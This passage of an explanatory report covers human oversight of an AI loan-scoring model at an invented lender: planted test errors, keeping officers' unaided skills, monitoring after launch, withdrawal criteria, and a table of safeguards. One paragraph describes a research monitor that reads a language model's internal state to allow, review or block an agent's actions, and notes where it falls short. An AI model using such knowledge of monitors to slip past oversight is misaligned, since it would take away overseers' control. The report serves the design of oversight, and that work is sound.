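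No real applicant should get a decision based on a planted error. The lender uses invented applications, or closed ones with the identifying details changed, and puts them in the normal queue so that officers can't easily recognise them. When an officer decides a test case, the software blocks the decision from being sent and immediately tells the officer about the error. Officers know that tests take place, but not when. Hunter and colleagues would let staff suspend the tests when the risk is too high, and have investigators check afterwards for harm, including anxiety among staff. The lender should also monitor the queue for delays, since test cases can hold up real ones.

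Hunter and colleagues suggest warning people who miss errors, then training them, and as a last resort removing the AI. They outlined a trial of this with about 150 medical students but had not run it. Planted errors alone may do little to keep officers alert. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking was worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeded 10%. Planting one error per 100 applications raises that chance from 5% to about 6%.

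### Keeping officers able to work without the model

A loan officer who catches errors this year may miss them in three years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only review a machine's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it. Their paper is about AI agents, which take many steps on their own, but the argument also applies to an officer who approves recommendations all day.

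The closest evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

Gan and Gan also show why a sensible employer might let skills decline. In their simulation, replacing a weak automated checker with a strong one raised the share of errors that staff and the checker caught together from 86.8% to 99.3%, which left the employer little reason to pay for practice. When the checker failed, staff caught 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weak checker. Retraining closed most of this gap within ten periods, but too late for decisions made when the failure began.

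Some industries require workers to keep in practice. Gan and Gan report that licensed American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how to keep them competent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American standard, covers staff proficiency and training without setting a minimum amount of practice for loan officers.

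The lender could have each officer work one day in ten without the model. If each of its twenty officers decides ten applications a day with the model and six without it, having two work unaided reduces the daily total from 200 to 192, and the lender needs another officer to make up the difference. To protect applicants, the lender runs the model after each unaided decision and has a colleague review any disagreement before the applicant gets an answer. Nobody has tested whether one day in ten is enough to maintain loan officers' unaided performance, so the lender has to measure it every few months and adjust the schedule.

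Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. An officer who misses planted errors might get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against staff. The lender could reduce this danger by giving managers only team averages and keeping individual results for training.

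### Monitoring after launch

The way officers use the model may change after it passes its launch tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. Override records are hard to interpret alone, since officers may disagree with the model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The lender can then plant errors to test whether officers miss more of them in the shorter reviews.

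Each month the lender checks the model itself by recalculating a sample of scores, repeating the labelling test on new bank statements, and comparing approvals and missed payments across groups. A provider's update to the language model could change what counts as "stable income" even if all ten weights stay the same.

Two Barclays analysts, Tatsat and Shater (2026), propose in *Beyond the Black Box* a way for banks to monitor AI agents that can call outside tools, such as a program that sends a message to a client. Before each action, the monitor they built reads the language model's internal state and estimates whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the next action is. The bank could then allow the action, send it for review or block it. The monitor breaks the internal state into labelled features so that staff can look for the reason behind a warning, but Tatsat and Shater acknowledge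 that a simpler monitor without these features predicts better.

Tatsat and Shater tested the monitor on two open models and public data, so their results aren't evidence that Barclays monitors credit decisions this way. Switching off the labelled features changed the monitor's warnings, but they didn't test whether those features cause the agent's actions. The lender doesn't need such a monitor for a model that adds up ten inputs, but it might want one if it later lets an AI agent request documents or write to applicants.

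Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study real workplaces. A lender that published its results from planted errors would add evidence from a real workplace.

### Withdrawing the model

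The lender should decide before launch what would make it stop using the model. Otherwise, once staff and budgets depend on the model, the lender will be tempted to excuse each bad result. Some criteria allow no exceptions, and the lender stops using the model the same day if a recalculated score doesn't match the original or a concept turns out to stand in for religion.

Others need a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, expects 5% of borrowers to miss one of their first three payments, and investigates if the figure reaches 7%. If the true rate were 5%, the lender would get a false alarm in fewer than one month in 200. If the true rate rose to 8%, it would get an alarm in about nine months out of ten. A recession could also raise the figure, so the lender keeps calculating its old three-weight score and checks whether the new model still predicts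 missed payments better than that score does.

The lender should also set a limit on overreliance. If officers with the model still make more mistakes than officers without it after training and a redesigned screen, the lender should stop showing them recommendations, even if the model itself is highly accurate.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight is effective only if people can detect errors, overseers are able to identify them, and interventions work. The lender should therefore rehearse a withdrawal by switching the model off for a day. If a fault affects only self-employed applicants, officers can assess those applications unaided while the model continues for everyone else. If the fault is wider, the lender can return to its old score, delay decisions or bring in outside help. Gan and Gan note that staff can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In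 their simulation, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raised the share of errors that unpractised staff caught from 21.5% to 50.6%. For the lender, this means sending more doubtful cases for a second opinion, which takes longer.

Turning the model off doesn't help applicants who have already been refused, so the lender should find the applications that the fault affected, have officers review them again, and tell applicants if the decision changes. It also has to keep the old model and its records, because a refused applicant may still be entitled to know how the lender reached the decision. The lender should honour each explanation card it has already issued until the card expires, unless doing so would repeat the fault that led to the withdrawal.

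The costs in the table are those of the invented lender.

| Risk | Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers accept wrong recommendations | Record a decision before seeing the model's | Mixed; forcing designs helped with meals but failed for violence risk | Ten hours of work a day |
| Nobody notices that officers have stopped checking | Planted errors mixed with correct cases | Sound as a measurement; untested as a way to change behaviour | Two or more test cases a day; possible resentment |
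| Officers lose the skill to work unaided | Regular days without the model; rotation | Observational evidence from medicine and aviation | One extra officer |
| Explanations don't match the model | Recalculated scores; edited bank statements | Strong for the sum, limited for concepts read from text | Staff time before launch and after every update |
| Explanations hide discrimination | Outcomes by group; paired applications | Good for finding differences, weaker for finding their cause | Collecting and protecting sensitive data |
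| Applicants game the score | Strategy-robust weights; inputs that are hard to fake | One field experiment, with a modest benefit | Slightly lower accuracy if nobody games the score |
| The model gets worse after launch | Withdrawal criteria set in advance; old score kept running | Standard statistics, but the thresholds are a judgement | Maintaining two scores and rehearsing a withdrawal |
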